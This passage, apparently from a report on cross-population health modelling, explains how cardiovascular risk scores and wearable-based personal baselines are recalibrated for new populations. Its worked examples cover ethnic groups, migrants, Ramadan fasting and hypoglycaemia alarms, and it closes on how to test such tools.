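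Shifting the intercept isn't enough when the predictions are too extreme. Suppose a local test gives a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0. Multiplying each log-odds by 0.7 turns a predicted 2% into 6.2% and a predicted 80% into 72.5%, while 50% stays at 50%. An intercept shift large enough to raise 2% to 6.2% would also raise 80% to 92.8%, making the high predictions even less accurate.

A common cause of a slope below 1 is overfitting, in which a model has learned chance patterns from a small training sample. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* warns that shifting the intercept is usually not enough for such models. A slope below 1 can also mean that some risk factors have weaker effects in the new population, in which case the model may need new weights.

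### New weights and local predictors

Sometimes only one weight is wrong. For example, a model from a high-income country might give diabetes too little weight when used in Mexico City. If the model doubles the odds for diabetes but should quadruple them, the correction δ is log(4) − log(2), or 0.693. Adding δ to the log-odds of people with diabetes doubles their predicted odds and leaves everyone else's prediction unchanged.

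Researchers can also add a predictor that the original model lacks. *Validation of the World Health Organization non-laboratory-based cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study of ten Chinese areas, suggests several, including waist circumference, treatment for high blood pressure, work stress and pollution at home or outdoors. The predictor must have been recorded before people fell ill, so a clinic whose records never mention cooking fuel cannot add it afterwards.

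The most extensive change is to re-estimate every weight in the model. China, Japan and South Korea each built their own heart-risk scores after unsatisfactory attempts to recalibrate American ones, according to *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea*. But a locally built score is not necessarily better. Many of these national scores lack external validation, and nobody had tested them across the three countries. In Singapore, Lim and colleagues concluded that established models were usable after local recalibration, although errors remained in some ethnic groups.

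### How few local cases make a heavy repair worse?

There is no agreed number of cases needed to re-estimate a model's weights. The common rule of at least 100 people who fall ill and 100 who don't is for testing a model, as Binuya and colleagues explain, not for re-estimating its weights. A rough calculation shows why one number could not suit every model.

Re-estimating a weight replaces a borrowed number, which may be wrong for the new population, with a local one that varies by chance. On average, the local estimate will be closer to the truth only if its standard error is smaller than the error in the borrowed weight. For a yes-or-no risk factor and a fairly rare disease, the square of that standard error is about:

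1 / (cases with the risk factor) + 1 / (cases without it)

If one case in five has diabetes, the formula gives 6.25 / N for N cases. The WHO model multiplies a 60-year-old man's risk of coronary disease by 1.90 if he has diabetes. The table shows how many local cases researchers would need before a new estimate was more accurate than that figure. The table uses the ratios for deaths from ischaemic heart disease given earlier as the true local ratios.

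| True local ratio for diabetes | Cases needed before re-estimation helps |
|---|---|
| 2.0, as in India | About 2,400 |
| 2.4, as in China | About 115 |
| 3.7, as in Mexico | About 14 |

With 100 cases, re-estimating the weight would help in the Mexican example but do harm in the other two. Real models would need more cases than these examples, because they have several related risk factors whose effects are hard to separate. Estimating an intercept takes far fewer cases. If the true odds were half the predicted odds, even three cases would on average give a better intercept than the original, though it would be much too uncertain to use in a clinic.

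Researchers don't know the true ratio in advance, so they need a rule for choosing how much of the model to update. One option is the closed testing procedure, which *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applied to heart-valve patients in the Netherlands. The procedure compares the original model with versions that have a shifted intercept, an adjusted intercept and slope, or a full set of new weights. It selects new weights only if the data give enough evidence that they differ from the old ones.

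Statistical evidence that a model's weights differ in a new population doesn't guarantee that changing them will usefully improve its predictions. In the multinomial regression study, the procedure selected new weights even though measures of performance hardly changed. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tested repeated updates and found that neither this procedure nor automatic refitting ever did better than simple recalibration, and both often needed substantially more data to do as well. A health service with a few dozen cases should therefore normally start by adjusting the intercept, unless it has strong outside evidence that a particular weight is wrong.

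### Recalibrating without a local cohort

Many countries have no suitable group of people whom researchers have followed for years. In 2024 van Daalen and colleagues knew of no heart-risk score developed specifically for African populations. The WHO charts and SCORE2 get round this by using published statistics. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (2021), by the SCORE2 working group, describes the European method, which works roughly like this:

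1. Estimate the weights from existing cohorts. The researchers used data on 677,684 people in 13 countries.
2. Group countries by their yearly rate of cardiovascular deaths. The low-risk region has fewer than 100 deaths per 100,000 people, and the very-high-risk region has at least 300.
3. Multiply the death rate for each age and sex by the number of fatal and non-fatal cases per death. These multipliers came from data on about 10.8 million people.
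4. Convert the yearly rates into an expected ten-year risk for each age group. A steady 600 cases per 100,000 people a year gives about 5.8%.
5. Enter the region's average blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors for each age group into the original model. The result is the predicted risk of an average person.
6. Compare expected and predicted risks across the age groups, and fit a line that converts one into the other.

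The line has this form:

log(−log(1 − corrected risk)) = a + b × log(−log(1 − original risk))

Suppose the original model predicts a risk of 4% for an average 50-year-old and 12% for an average 65-year-old, but regional rates imply 8% and 20%. If each risk p is transformed to ln(−ln(1 − p)), the line through the two points has intercept a = 0.27 and slope b = 0.86. Applying this line raises a 50-year-old smoker's predicted risk from 8% to 14.3%, although nobody has followed smokers in that region to find out how many fall ill.

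For the WHO charts, Kaptoge and colleagues took rates of heart attack and stroke directly from the Global Burden of Disease study, a project that estimates disease rates worldwide. They adjusted the heart and stroke models separately because the balance between the two diseases differs by region. They then combined the two risks, assuming they were independent. A 6% risk of heart disease and a 5% risk of stroke give a combined risk of 1 − 0.94 × 0.95, or 10.7%.

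These adjustments have large effects. A 50-year-old male smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 140, a total cholesterol of 5.5 mmol/L and an HDL cholesterol of 1.3 has a SCORE2 risk of 5.9% in a low-risk European country and 14.0% in a very-high-risk one. *Risk prediction of cardiovascular disease in the Asia-Pacific region* (Hageman, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method and the same death-rate cut-offs. In its low-risk region, a non-smoking man with the same readings has a risk of 7%, higher than the 5.9% for the smoker in low-risk Europe. Two regions in the same death-rate band can therefore need different corrections.

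### When the statistics are wrong or old

This method assumes that the weights estimated in the original cohorts also hold in the new population. Hageman and colleagues refitted the model in several Asia-Pacific cohorts and found similar weights, which is good evidence that the model can be adjusted without re-estimating them in those populations. But none of the 19 cohorts that the WHO team used for external validation came from Africa or Latin America.

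Recalibration also depends on accurate death records. Suppose a country's true rate is 320 cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 people, but its registry captures only 60% of them. The recorded rate would be 192, which would place the country in the high-risk region instead of the very-high-risk one. If researchers recalibrated the model for that country alone, its predictions would be roughly 40% too low. If doctors instead attributed unexplained deaths to heart disease, the predictions would be too high. Hageman and colleagues acknowledge that their mortality data were often of lower quality in high-risk and very-high-risk countries, where an error would affect the most patients.

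The SCORE2 working group had no suitable data on cases per death for the very-high-risk region, so it used the multipliers from the high-risk region. Those multipliers were lower than the ones for lower-risk regions. If that trend extends to the very-high-risk region, the borrowed multipliers are too large and the charts overestimate risk there.

Even rates that were once correct cause errors when they go out of date. If disease incidence falls by 3% a year, it will be 26% lower after ten years, and a chart based on the original rate will predict 36% too many cases. Van Daalen and colleagues suggest updating scores, for example every five to ten years, where rates are changing quickly. They accept that projecting one year's rates over the next ten is an assumption, but argue that it may be a smaller one than relying on a cohort recruited decades ago.

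The Global Burden of Disease study has few or no local records for many countries. The WHO team's recalibrated predictions closely matched the study's rates, which showed that the adjustment had worked as intended but not that the rates were right. The team also ran a stronger check on patients from New Zealand, the only nationally representative cohort available to it, and found good agreement over five years. SCORE2 Asia-Pacific's predictions matched observed disease well in cohorts from Thailand and Singapore but were too high in those from South Korea and Brunei.

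The choice of score still makes a large difference in countries without such checks. *Regional variations in cardiovascular risk predictions*, published in December 2025, applied three scores to national surveys from 53 countries, covering 86,430 people aged 40 to 69. The table shows the share of people each score put at moderate or high risk.

| Region | WHO | SCORE2 | Framingham |
|---|---|---|---|
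| South Asia | 12.6% | 18.2% | 29.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 16.3% | 22.7% | 33.9% |

In a South Asian population of ten million people in this age group, the WHO score would flag about 1.3 million and Framingham 2.9 million. The surveys can't show which figure is more accurate, because nobody followed the participants to see who fell ill. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the risk categories. Across all 53 countries, the average risk was 3.7% under SCORE2 and 7.8% under the WHO model, yet SCORE2 classified more people in both of these regions as being at moderate or high risk.

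### Fine-tuning machine-learned models

A neural network can have millions of weights, too many for researchers to examine and correct one at a time. They can adapt it through transfer learning, which means reusing what a model learned from one population or task for another. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on local records. Researchers can update every weight or freeze most of the network and retrain only its last layers.

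To stop a small local data set from changing the model too much, they can add a penalty for moving away from the original weights:

training loss = error on local records + λ × (distance from the original weights)²

A large λ keeps the model close to the original, while a λ near zero lets local data change it more. Researchers should choose λ by testing several values on local patients left out of training. Small samples are a problem here too. Van Daalen and colleagues note that, without a very large data set, training on different samples from the same population can produce very different models and predictions for individuals.

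Fine-tuning can help a lot when the original training data lacked local examples, as it did for the small language model whose score on questions about Indian food nearly doubled. But better recognition doesn't guarantee correct probabilities. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, although only 5% of its population has the disease. The odds of disease are 1 to 1 in the training sample but 1 to 19 in the population, so even a model that fits the sample perfectly will give odds 19 times too high. After fine-tuning, the hospital must still make the simplest correction, which is to subtract log(19), or 2.94, from each log-odds.

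Local records are often spread across hospitals that cannot legally share them. Federated learning lets these hospitals train one model without pooling patient data. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and returns the changed weights. The server averages the weights, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more patients, and sends the updated model back for another round.

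This keeps the records in place, but it doesn't tailor the shared model to any one hospital. A hospital in Kathmandu with 2,000 of a network's 100,000 records has only a 2% share in the average, so it may still need to fine-tune or recalibrate the model for its own patients. The hospitals also need to define diseases the same way and protect the weights they exchange, which can sometimes reveal information about individual patients.

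### Country, ethnic group or habit?

All these corrections require deciding who counts as local. Countries are convenient because governments publish national death rates, but a national average can hide large differences. Hageman and colleagues suggest that their method could work for areas as small as a neighbourhood if the data were good enough. But smaller areas have fewer cases, which makes estimates less precise. Researchers can estimate an area's overall rate to within about 20% from 100 cases, and only to within about 40% from 25.

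*Beyond SCORE2*, a 2026 proposal for a Romanian risk algorithm, accepts that calibration to local mortality is necessary but criticises using a person's country in place of their physiology. Two Romanians with the same readings get the same regional correction even if one has a much healthier diet.

Terms for ethnicity in a risk model can capture some differences within a country. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* (Ching, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) compares the American, European and Singaporean approaches. Singapore's adapted Framingham score has separate columns for each ethnic group. Among 45-year-old male smokers with a systolic blood pressure of 160 and the same cholesterol readings, it gives a ten-year risk of coronary disease of 9% for Chinese men, 14% for Malay men and 19% for Indian men.

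The case for keeping these columns is that the differences are real and other measurements don't fully explain them. Indian and Chinese Singaporeans have similar incomes and education, but being Indian is an independent risk factor for a heart attack. Malays have a higher risk of dying from a heart attack outside hospital, even after adjusting for income, education, employment and housing. If these three men received the same prediction, it would probably be too high for the Chinese man or too low for the Indian man.

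The American Heart Association left race out of PREVENT to avoid suggesting that race is a biological cause of disease. Racial terms also pose a practical problem, because the same label can go with different risks in different places. Ching and colleagues report that Black people have a lower cardiovascular risk than white people in the UK but a higher one in the United States. European guidelines suggest multiplying SCORE2 predictions by 0.7 for Black African people and 0.85 for Black Caribbean people, based on a British score. Using those multipliers in Chicago would lower predictions for people whose risk is higher than average.

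Leaving race out of a risk model doesn't remove differences in accuracy between racial groups. PREVENT omits race, but it underestimates the risk of heart attack and stroke in Black Americans and overestimates the risk of heart failure in Asian Americans. Clinicians can add a postcode-based index of neighbourhood deprivation, which covers poverty, education, single-parent households and rented housing, but this version overestimated risk in Hispanic and Asian people. Ching and colleagues also cite an estimate that PREVENT could make 15.8 million fewer US adults eligible for statins or blood-pressure medication, with Black Americans most affected. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of removing race, because PREVENT also uses newer data than the older equations and different predictors.

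The most direct solution would be to measure what people eat and how they live rather than guess from an ethnic label. Ching and colleagues warn that blaming high rates of heart disease among Malays on traditional food rich in coconut milk oversimplifies their culture and reinforces stereotypes. A score that included diet would distinguish a Malay man who eats such food every day from his brother who rarely does.

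INTERHEART, a score from a study in 52 countries, includes diet, lifestyle and psychological factors. However, its researchers compared heart-attack patients with a chosen group of controls, so the score can't give an absolute risk. They could set the overall level of risk from regional disease rates, as with SCORE2, but would then need the average of every predictor for each age and sex. Many countries have these averages for blood pressure, but few are likely to have them for salt intake or shift work. The SCORE2 working group had no data on nutrition or physical activity in its cohorts and registries.

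Poor measurement also reduces the benefit. If half the variation in a one-day food diary is random error, a simple model will estimate only about half the true effect of diet. Watches could measure steps and sleep more consistently, but data from the people who buy them are a poor basis for national averages.

### Migrants and mixed families

If the 50-year-old smoker from the SCORE2 example moves from a very-high-risk country to a low-risk one, his predicted risk falls from 14.0% to 5.9% as soon as his new doctor selects the country, even though his arteries have not changed. The lower figure may become more accurate as his diet, air and medical care change, but the chart has no input for how long he has lived there.

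An ethnic multiplier is a problem because it never changes. The European guidelines suggest multiplying the predicted risk by 1.7 for people of Pakistani origin and by 1.3 for those of Indian or Bangladeshi origin. If a man who left Lahore last year and his neighbour whose grandparents left in 1960 both started with a prediction of 10%, both would get 17%. The multiplier is also lower for Bangladeshis than for Pakistanis, although other British data show the highest risk among Bangladeshis. Both could be right if the score's other inputs, such as smoking, already reflect Bangladeshis' extra risk. Applying a multiplier to a score with different inputs could therefore count some risks twice or miss others.

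The categories are even harder to apply to people from mixed families. Singapore registers a child under the ethnicity of either parent or under both. If the smoker in the Singaporean example had an Indian father and a Chinese mother, his estimated risk could be 19% or 9%, depending on which column his doctor chose. Averaging the two would give 14%, but there is no reason to assume that his risk falls midway between those of his parents' groups. In one study of Asian and Pacific Islander populations in California, people of mixed race had higher rates of cardiovascular disease than single-race Pacific Islanders. Singapore's score applies the Chinese column, which has the lowest risks in this example, to people registered as "other".

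Direct measurements work best for both migrants and people of mixed ancestry, since a migrant's blood pressure and diet can change gradually and a person of mixed ancestry doesn't have to choose a category. Until countries have better data on habits, a health service could set the general level of risk from recent local rates, include whatever it can measure reliably, and then check whether a term for ethnicity still improves calibration. For migrants, it could add years since arrival as a predictor and test whether their risk moves towards that of people born in the country.

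## Can a person's own history replace the population baseline?

With a personal baseline, nobody has to decide which population a person belongs to. This helps with recent migrants and people whose parents come from different ethnic groups, who may not fit any group average well but can supply a month of their own readings.

The usual method takes the readings from a recent window, such as the last 28 days, and calculates their average, m, and their spread, s (the standard deviation). It then turns the latest reading, x, into a deviation score:

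score = (x − m) / s

The software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, often 2 in either direction. The window then moves forward by a day. In an early example, *Digital Health* counted a participant's heart-rate and skin-temperature readings that were more than two standard deviations above that person's mean, and compared the count with a blood marker of inflammation. Some researchers don't adjust for how much a person's readings vary. The American DETECT study, described in *Assessment of Prolonged Physiological and Behavioral Changes Associated With COVID-19 Infection*, subtracted each person's baseline average from the day's resting heart rate. A rise of five beats per minute therefore counts the same whether a person's heart rate normally varies a lot or hardly at all.

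Suppose the population norm for sleep is 7.5 hours with a spread of 45 minutes, and a woman usually sleeps six hours with a nightly spread of 24 minutes.

| Her night | Score against the population | Score against her own history |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 hours | −3.3 | −2.5 |

The population baseline would trigger an alarm on about half of her nights, while her own baseline would flag only the five-hour night. A personal baseline can also detect changes that a population norm would miss. If her brother usually sleeps 8.5 hours with the same nightly spread, a seven-hour night scores −0.7 against the population but −3.75 against his own history.

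### When the habit is the illness

Suppose she sleeps six hours because she has untreated sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night. Her typical score is still 0, because the disorder affected every night in the window. If treatment lets her sleep 7.5 hours, her score rises to +3.75 and the app flags her recovery as abnormal.

A slow decline can also go unnoticed. If her sleep shortens by a minute a night, she loses an hour and a half in three months. But each night is only about 15 minutes below the average of the previous 28, a score of about −0.6. Comparing this month's average with last year's would reveal the loss. In *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that most current models are poorly suited to estimating personal baselines or following gradual change because they match short stretches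 of sensor data to fixed labels.

A personal baseline is a descriptive baseline for a group of one. It can show that something has changed, but not that the starting point was healthy. The woman with apnoea needs a second check based on health outcomes, such as a count of breathing disturbances.

### Resting heart rate and infection

Resting heart rate is a good candidate for a personal baseline because it differs much more between people than from night to night in the same person. *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power* (2025) analysed sleeping heart rates from 46,217 Oura ring users. In May 2020, readings varied more across the whole group than within about 99% of individual users. To detect the small rise in heart rate at weekends, the researchers needed about 40 times as many pairs of readings when they compared nights from different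 people as when they compared each person's weekend nights with their own weekday nights.

The effect of weekends also varied between users. In the quarter of users with the largest rise, heart rate was typically 3.2 beats per minute higher on weekend nights, while in the quarter at the other end it was half a beat lower. An app could therefore learn a separate weekend baseline for each user, but it would need to use the correct weekend for where they live. The researchers counted Friday and Saturday nights as weekend nights, but in Qatar and Egypt, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday, the nights before a day off are Thursday and Friday. Different weekends would hardly have affected the study, since only 1,177 participants lived in Asia and 106 in Africa.

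Personal baselines have helped predict infections. *Artificial intelligence in infection surveillance*, a review, reports that standardising resting heart rate for each person predicted flu-like illness significantly better than one fixed threshold. But a higher heart rate doesn't show what caused it. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate*, which covers 92,457 adults, notes that smaller studies have linked daily changes to asthma attacks and phases of the menstrual cycle as well as infections.

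In a large randomised trial, an alarm performed badly even with months of personal data. Zwiers, Brakenhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm*, randomised 17,825 people in the Netherlands. Participants wore a bracelet at night, and a learning phase of up to three months established each person's normal readings. The main comparison was then between an algorithm that used both the bracelet data and the symptoms participants reported, and one that used only the symptoms.

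Over three months, the bracelet algorithm sent at least one alert to 128 of the 129 people who were infected and to 1,777 of the 1,791 who were not. Of those who received an alert, 6.7% had an infection, the same share as in the whole group, so receiving an alert did not help identify who had been infected. In the symptom-only group, 7.6% of people with an alert had an infection, compared with 5.8% overall.

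Nightly readings are part of the problem because each one is another chance for a false alarm. If healthy readings follow a bell curve and nights are independent, a reading more than two standard deviations above average occurs by chance on 2.3% of nights. Over 90 nights, about 87% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would cut that to about 11%, but would miss milder illness. Apple's rule of waiting until two metrics are out of range also reduces false alarms.

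Repeated testing can't explain the whole failure. In a separate analysis of single days, the algorithm sent alerts on 50% to 62% of days without infection and 45% to 52% of days with infection. That is no better than chance, although each group in this analysis had at most 21 people. The developers had chosen a sensitive threshold to catch infections without symptoms.

The trial also found that the bracelet algorithm gave its first alert a median of seven days before a positive test, compared with zero days for symptoms alone. But seven days was the maximum possible, because the researchers looked only at the week before the test. Zwiers and colleagues also acknowledge that an algorithm that sends many false alerts will often send one early.

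Applying an illness model to new users can cause further errors. In *A Cross-Study Analysis of Wearable Datasets*, Kasl, Soltani and colleagues (2024) compared four studies, each with thousands of wearable users. Even the relationship between resting heart rate and age was inconsistent across the studies. The researchers then trained a common type of model to predict positive virus tests, flu symptoms and fever symptoms, and tested it across the datasets. Most models did worse on data from another study, mainly because the same readings went with a different probability of illness (concept shift).

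Subtracting someone's usual heart rate removes differences in level between people, but it would not necessarily fix the problem. A rise of five beats per minute may still indicate infection in one group and late dinners in another.

### What changes during Ramadan

Late dinners are part of a much larger change for many Muslims during Ramadan. For 29 or 30 days, they do not eat or drink between dawn and sunset. They break the fast with a meal called iftar and eat another, suhoor, before dawn. *Examination of sleep in relation to dietary and lifestyle behaviors during Ramadan* puts the world's Muslim population at about 2 billion and the daily fast at 11 to 20 hours, depending on place and season. These changes in routine occur in healthy people, and software developers can look up the start date in advance.

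Sleep usually gets shorter. *Religious fasting and its impacts on individual, public, and planetary health* cites a meta-analysis that found a fall from 7.2 to 6.4 hours a night and slightly more daytime sleepiness, though almost all its studies relied on self-reports. *Chrono-nutrition and sleep*, a review of 65 studies, found shorter nights in 31, no change in 20 and longer nights in four. Naps grew longer in nine of the ten studies that reported on them, so a watch that records only night-time sleep would exaggerate the loss.

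How far sleep moves later is less predictable. *Does Ramadan fasting influence time-motion metrics and psychophysiological responses in soccer players* measured sleep with motion sensors and found that it fell from 454 to 400 minutes. The players fell asleep 47 minutes later and woke 18 minutes earlier, though neither shift was statistically significant, so the midpoint of their sleep moved only about 15 minutes later. *Recent Evidence on the Impact of Ramadan Diurnal Intermittent Fasting* reports that bedtimes and rising times quickly become later among people living as they normally would in Ramadan. Studies that controlled sleep schedules, light and meals found no change in the body clock. The evening routine, which differs between households, therefore seems to matter more than the fast.

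During Ramadan, activity shifts towards the night. In a study described in *Energy Metabolism and Intermittent Fasting*, motion-sensor counts were 45% lower in the morning and 23% lower in the afternoon during Ramadan than afterwards, but three times as high at night. A watch that compared a fasting user's afternoon steps with those from an ordinary month might prompt him to walk more in the heat, when he can't drink.

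Average glucose can stay about the same while the daily pattern changes. *Ramadan Fasting and Maternal and Fetal Outcomes in Pregnant Women* reproduces sensor data from 54 people with type 2 diabetes whose average glucose was similar before and during Ramadan. Their glucose swung more widely during Ramadan, with the lowest point just before iftar and the highest after it. Bashir, Al-Homaid and colleagues (2025), in *Fasting during Ramadan is associated with changes in activity*, found the same pattern in 18 adults in Qatar who wore a glucose sensor and a Fitbit. These participants spent 83% of the time in the target range during Ramadan and 77% before it, but in such a small group the difference could easily be due to chance. Doctors had also adjusted the participants' medication, and the study took place in early 2020, when the pandemic was changing people's routines.

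### Running a month of fasting through a 28-day window

Suppose a woman's sleep midpoint, halfway between falling asleep and waking, is usually 3:00 a.m., with a nightly spread of half an hour. When Ramadan begins, it moves to 5:00 a.m. This shift is much bigger than the footballers', but possible for someone who stays up late with relatives. The table shows the score for a typical night, using the 28 nights before it as the baseline.

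| Night | Average in the window | Spread in the window | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st of Ramadan | 3:00 | 30 minutes | +4.0 |
| 2nd | 3:04 | 37 minutes | +3.1 |
| 5th | 3:17 | 52 minutes | +2.0 |
| 8th | 3:30 | 60 minutes | +1.5 |
| 15th | 4:00 | 67 minutes | +0.9 |
| 29th | 5:00 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| 1st after Ramadan | 5:00 | 30 minutes | −4.0 |

With a threshold of 2, the watch would give false alarms on about the first four nights. The alarms would then stop, partly because the average had moved and partly because the mixture of old and new nights had widened the spread. When she returned to her usual routine after Ramadan, the false alarms would start again in the other direction.

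The baseline is also unreliable during the quiet period in between, because for several weeks it mixes ordinary and fasting nights and matches neither. After two weeks, the window contains 14 nights with midpoints around 3:00 and 14 around 5:00. A midpoint of 6:10 then scores only 1.9 and triggers no alarm, even though it is more than an hour later than her new routine.

A shorter window would adapt sooner. Apple's bedtime comparison uses 13 nights, so by the middle of Ramadan it would contain only Ramadan nights. But a short window also makes a harmful change, such as the first weeks of insomnia, part of the baseline sooner.

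### Asking the user, and keeping two baselines

The simplest remedy is to ask users about fasting, naps and shift work. The app in the Dutch trial already had a daily diary for alcohol, medication and other things that could affect the readings, and a similar diary could include these questions. It should ask about fasting every day, because people may stop when they are ill or travelling. Guessing from a user's location would be less reliable, since not everyone in Doha fasts and many people in Birmingham do. Answers about fasting can reveal a person's religion, so the question should be optional and the app should not share the answer.

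Once the app has this information, it can keep separate baselines for different routines. A nurse who works two weeks of days and two of nights might have sleep midpoints of 3:00 and 11:00. A single 28-day baseline would average them to 7:00 with a spread of about four hours, and almost none of her sleep times would look unusual. With one baseline for each shift pattern, the spread could fall back to half an hour.

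For Ramadan, the software can save the ordinary baseline on the last day before the fast, start a new one, and restore the old one afterwards. It could also reuse last year's fasting baseline. Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year in the Western calendar, so the times of dawn and sunset change. Recording sleep and meals as hours before or after sunset, instead of by clock time, would make the years easier to compare. Holiday evenings after the fast may also run late, so for a few days the software should allow extra variation before treating a late night as a warning.

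### Blending personal and population estimates

A new fasting baseline has the same weakness as a new watch, which is that it starts with no data. Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Is It You or Your Environment?*, put the time needed for a stable personal baseline at roughly 7 to 30 days. Until then, software can blend the person's average with a population average:

baseline = w × population average + (1 − w) × personal average

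A standard choice for the weight is:

w = σ² / (σ² + n × τ²)

Here n is the number of nights recorded, σ is the person's spread from night to night, and τ is the spread of averages between people. The population gets more weight when there are few nights, when the person's readings vary a lot, or when people's averages are similar.

For the six-hour sleeper, σ is 24 minutes and τ is 45 minutes. After one six-hour night, w is 0.22 and the baseline is 6 hours 20 minutes. After seven such nights, w is 0.04 and the baseline is within four minutes of her own average. A population norm from the wrong country would therefore have little effect on her baseline after the first week. If her sleep varied by 90 minutes from night to night, the norm would still have a weight of 0.36 after a week, so a wrong norm would shift her baseline more.

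The same formula can prevent most of the false alarms at the start of Ramadan. Suppose that, in data from other fasting people, the sleep midpoint moves an hour later on average, with a spread of an hour between people. The app would then predict that the woman's midpoint will move from 3:00 to 4:00. Combining the spread between people with her nightly variation gives a spread of 67 minutes, so her first night at 5:00 scores 0.9 instead of 4. After that night, w is 0.2 and the baseline is 4:48. After two weeks, the baseline is 4:59 and the spread is about 31 minutes, so the late night at 6:10 scores 2.3 and triggers an alarm. This method still requires a population baseline, but it comes from people who are fasting.

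Dey and Biswas, who work for a health-technology company, propose using genes as the starting point instead. In their example, two people both have a heart-rate variability (the variation in time between beats) of 55 milliseconds. If one person's genes predict 80 and the other's predict 30, that reading is low for the first and high for the second. As readings accumulate, the personal average gradually replaces the genetic prediction.

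The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no test of whether it improves predictions. The paper also acknowledges that genetic estimates are weak. Twin studies suggest that genes explain 40% to 50% of the variation in whether people are early or late types, but the common variants that a typical test could use explain only 14%. The estimates become less certain when researchers apply results from one ancestry group to another, so this method could bring back the population problem that a personal baseline was meant to avoid.

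Giving the genetic estimate a minimum weight is also questionable. If that minimum were 10%, a person with a prediction of 80 and a true long-term average of 55 would have a baseline of 57.5 forever. With the standard formula, the error would shrink towards zero.

Blending doesn't help the woman with apnoea either. If the app gave equal weight to her six hours and the norm of 7.5 hours, her baseline would be 6 hours 45 minutes. An ordinary night would score −1.9, just short of the alarm threshold, so the app still wouldn't alert her. Blending makes up for a shortage of personal data, but the app needs a separate health standard to find a long-standing illness.

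### Alarms that should not adapt to the fast

Low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia) is dangerous whether or not a person expects it. Suppose a man's glucose before iftar during Ramadan averages 75 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 8. A reading of 65 is only 1.25 standard deviations below his average, but it is also below 70, the usual limit for hypoglycaemia. An app that used only his fasting baseline would miss it.

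*Glycemic Dynamics and Management Strategies in Individuals With Type 1 Diabetes* cites a study of people with type 1 diabetes in which severe hypoglycaemia was 4.7 times as frequent during Ramadan as at other times. Bashir and colleagues found that vigorous exercise during fasting hours was associated with more time at low glucose in their participants with type 2 diabetes. Activity peaked in the hour before iftar, when glucose was lowest. The app should therefore stop prompting users to meet their usual step target during the fast and keep the glucose alarm on.

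*Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* (Alkhateeb, AlSaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses the calendar to predict when glucose will be low, without changing what counts as low. The researchers followed 33 adults with type 1 diabetes in Qatar during Ramadan 2023 and the month after. The model used 36 hours of glucose and wristband data, along with features such as the hours until iftar and suhoor, to predict hypoglycaemia in the next hour.

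The best model had an AUROC of 0.867 on people left out of training. At the chosen threshold, it caught 77% of the hours with hypoglycaemia, but only 14% of its alarms were correct. Hypoglycaemia occurred in about 4% of hours, so a typical user would get about five alarms a day, and on average fewer than one would be correct. Some people might accept that during a dangerous month, while others would turn the alarms off.

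Adding time features and using the longer window improved the predictions. The time features included ordinary clock times as well as the Ramadan periods, so the improvement doesn't show how much the religious calendar contributed. The researchers reported that the model worked well as participants went from fasting to normal eating. All the participants used the same insulin pump and wristband and attended one health service, so the model still needs testing with other devices and at other services.

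### Health assistants that can take context into account

A health assistant built on a language model could ask about all of this in conversation. A user could write that she is fasting, naps after work and has a wedding on Thursday, even if the developer had not built a field for each. Wu and colleagues note that ChatGPT Health and Claude Healthcare have begun to combine wearable data with conversation. In Gulf News' *Ramadan 2026 UAE* (2026), a family doctor in the United Arab Emirates recommended AI wearables for guidance during the fast, so people may already be relying on such advice.

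Some assistants also calculate personal baselines. *VitalAgent* (2026) describes one that stores each person's resting heart rate, the current deviation from it and a rough level of movement, so it can distinguish a fast pulse during a run from a fast pulse at rest. To interpret a fast pulse at rest at two in the morning during Ramadan, the assistant would also need a record that the user had just eaten a large meal.

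The best available test of personalised advice comes from Google's SensorFM project, in which Narayanswamy and colleagues had a language model write health summaries for 31 real people. The model received wearable data alone, with SensorFM's predictions, or with actual health measurements. Four clinicians rated every summary for possible harm, use of context, personalisation, justification and relevance, giving 1,860 ratings. Adding the predictions to the wearable data made the summaries more personal, safer and better suited to the context, and these summaries were not rated significantly worse than those written with the actual measurements.

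"Context" in this test meant demographic details, Fitbit data and health information. The experiment did not vary whether a person was fasting, napping or working nights, so it can't show whether the assistant would adapt its advice correctly to these routines. No published test seems to do this for local routines. One likely reason, which Wu and colleagues point to, is that wearable datasets often lack consistent information about behaviour and surroundings.

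Researchers could run such a test without a new sensor or years of follow-up. They could give an assistant the same week of data twice, once with a note that the user was fasting, and have clinicians decide beforehand which advice should change. A good answer would move the exercise suggestion to after iftar but keep the warning about low glucose. The cases should also include someone who is not fasting, such as a Hindu accountant in Doha, because an assistant that assumed she was fasting could give her the wrong advice about meals and exercise for a month.

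## How can performance be checked across cultural settings, and who requires it?

Within a few weeks, clinicians could check the advice a health assistant gives to someone who is fasting. Checking a risk score or an illness alarm takes longer, because researchers have to recruit suitable people and wait to see who falls ill. That time is wasted if they recruit the wrong people or set the rules for the check after seeing the results.

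### Start with a claim that could turn out false

To be testable, a claim about a health app's performance should specify the people, the disease, the period and the action. "The app works in Indonesia" is too vague. A better claim would be that, among adults aged 40 to 69 in Java with no history of heart disease or stroke, the app's predicted ten-year risks of these diseases match the rates that follow, and that sending everyone with a risk above 10% to a doctor does more good than sending nobody. The researchers should also decide in advance which groups to report separately and how large an error they would accept, so that they can't later pick the threshold or the group that makes the app look best.

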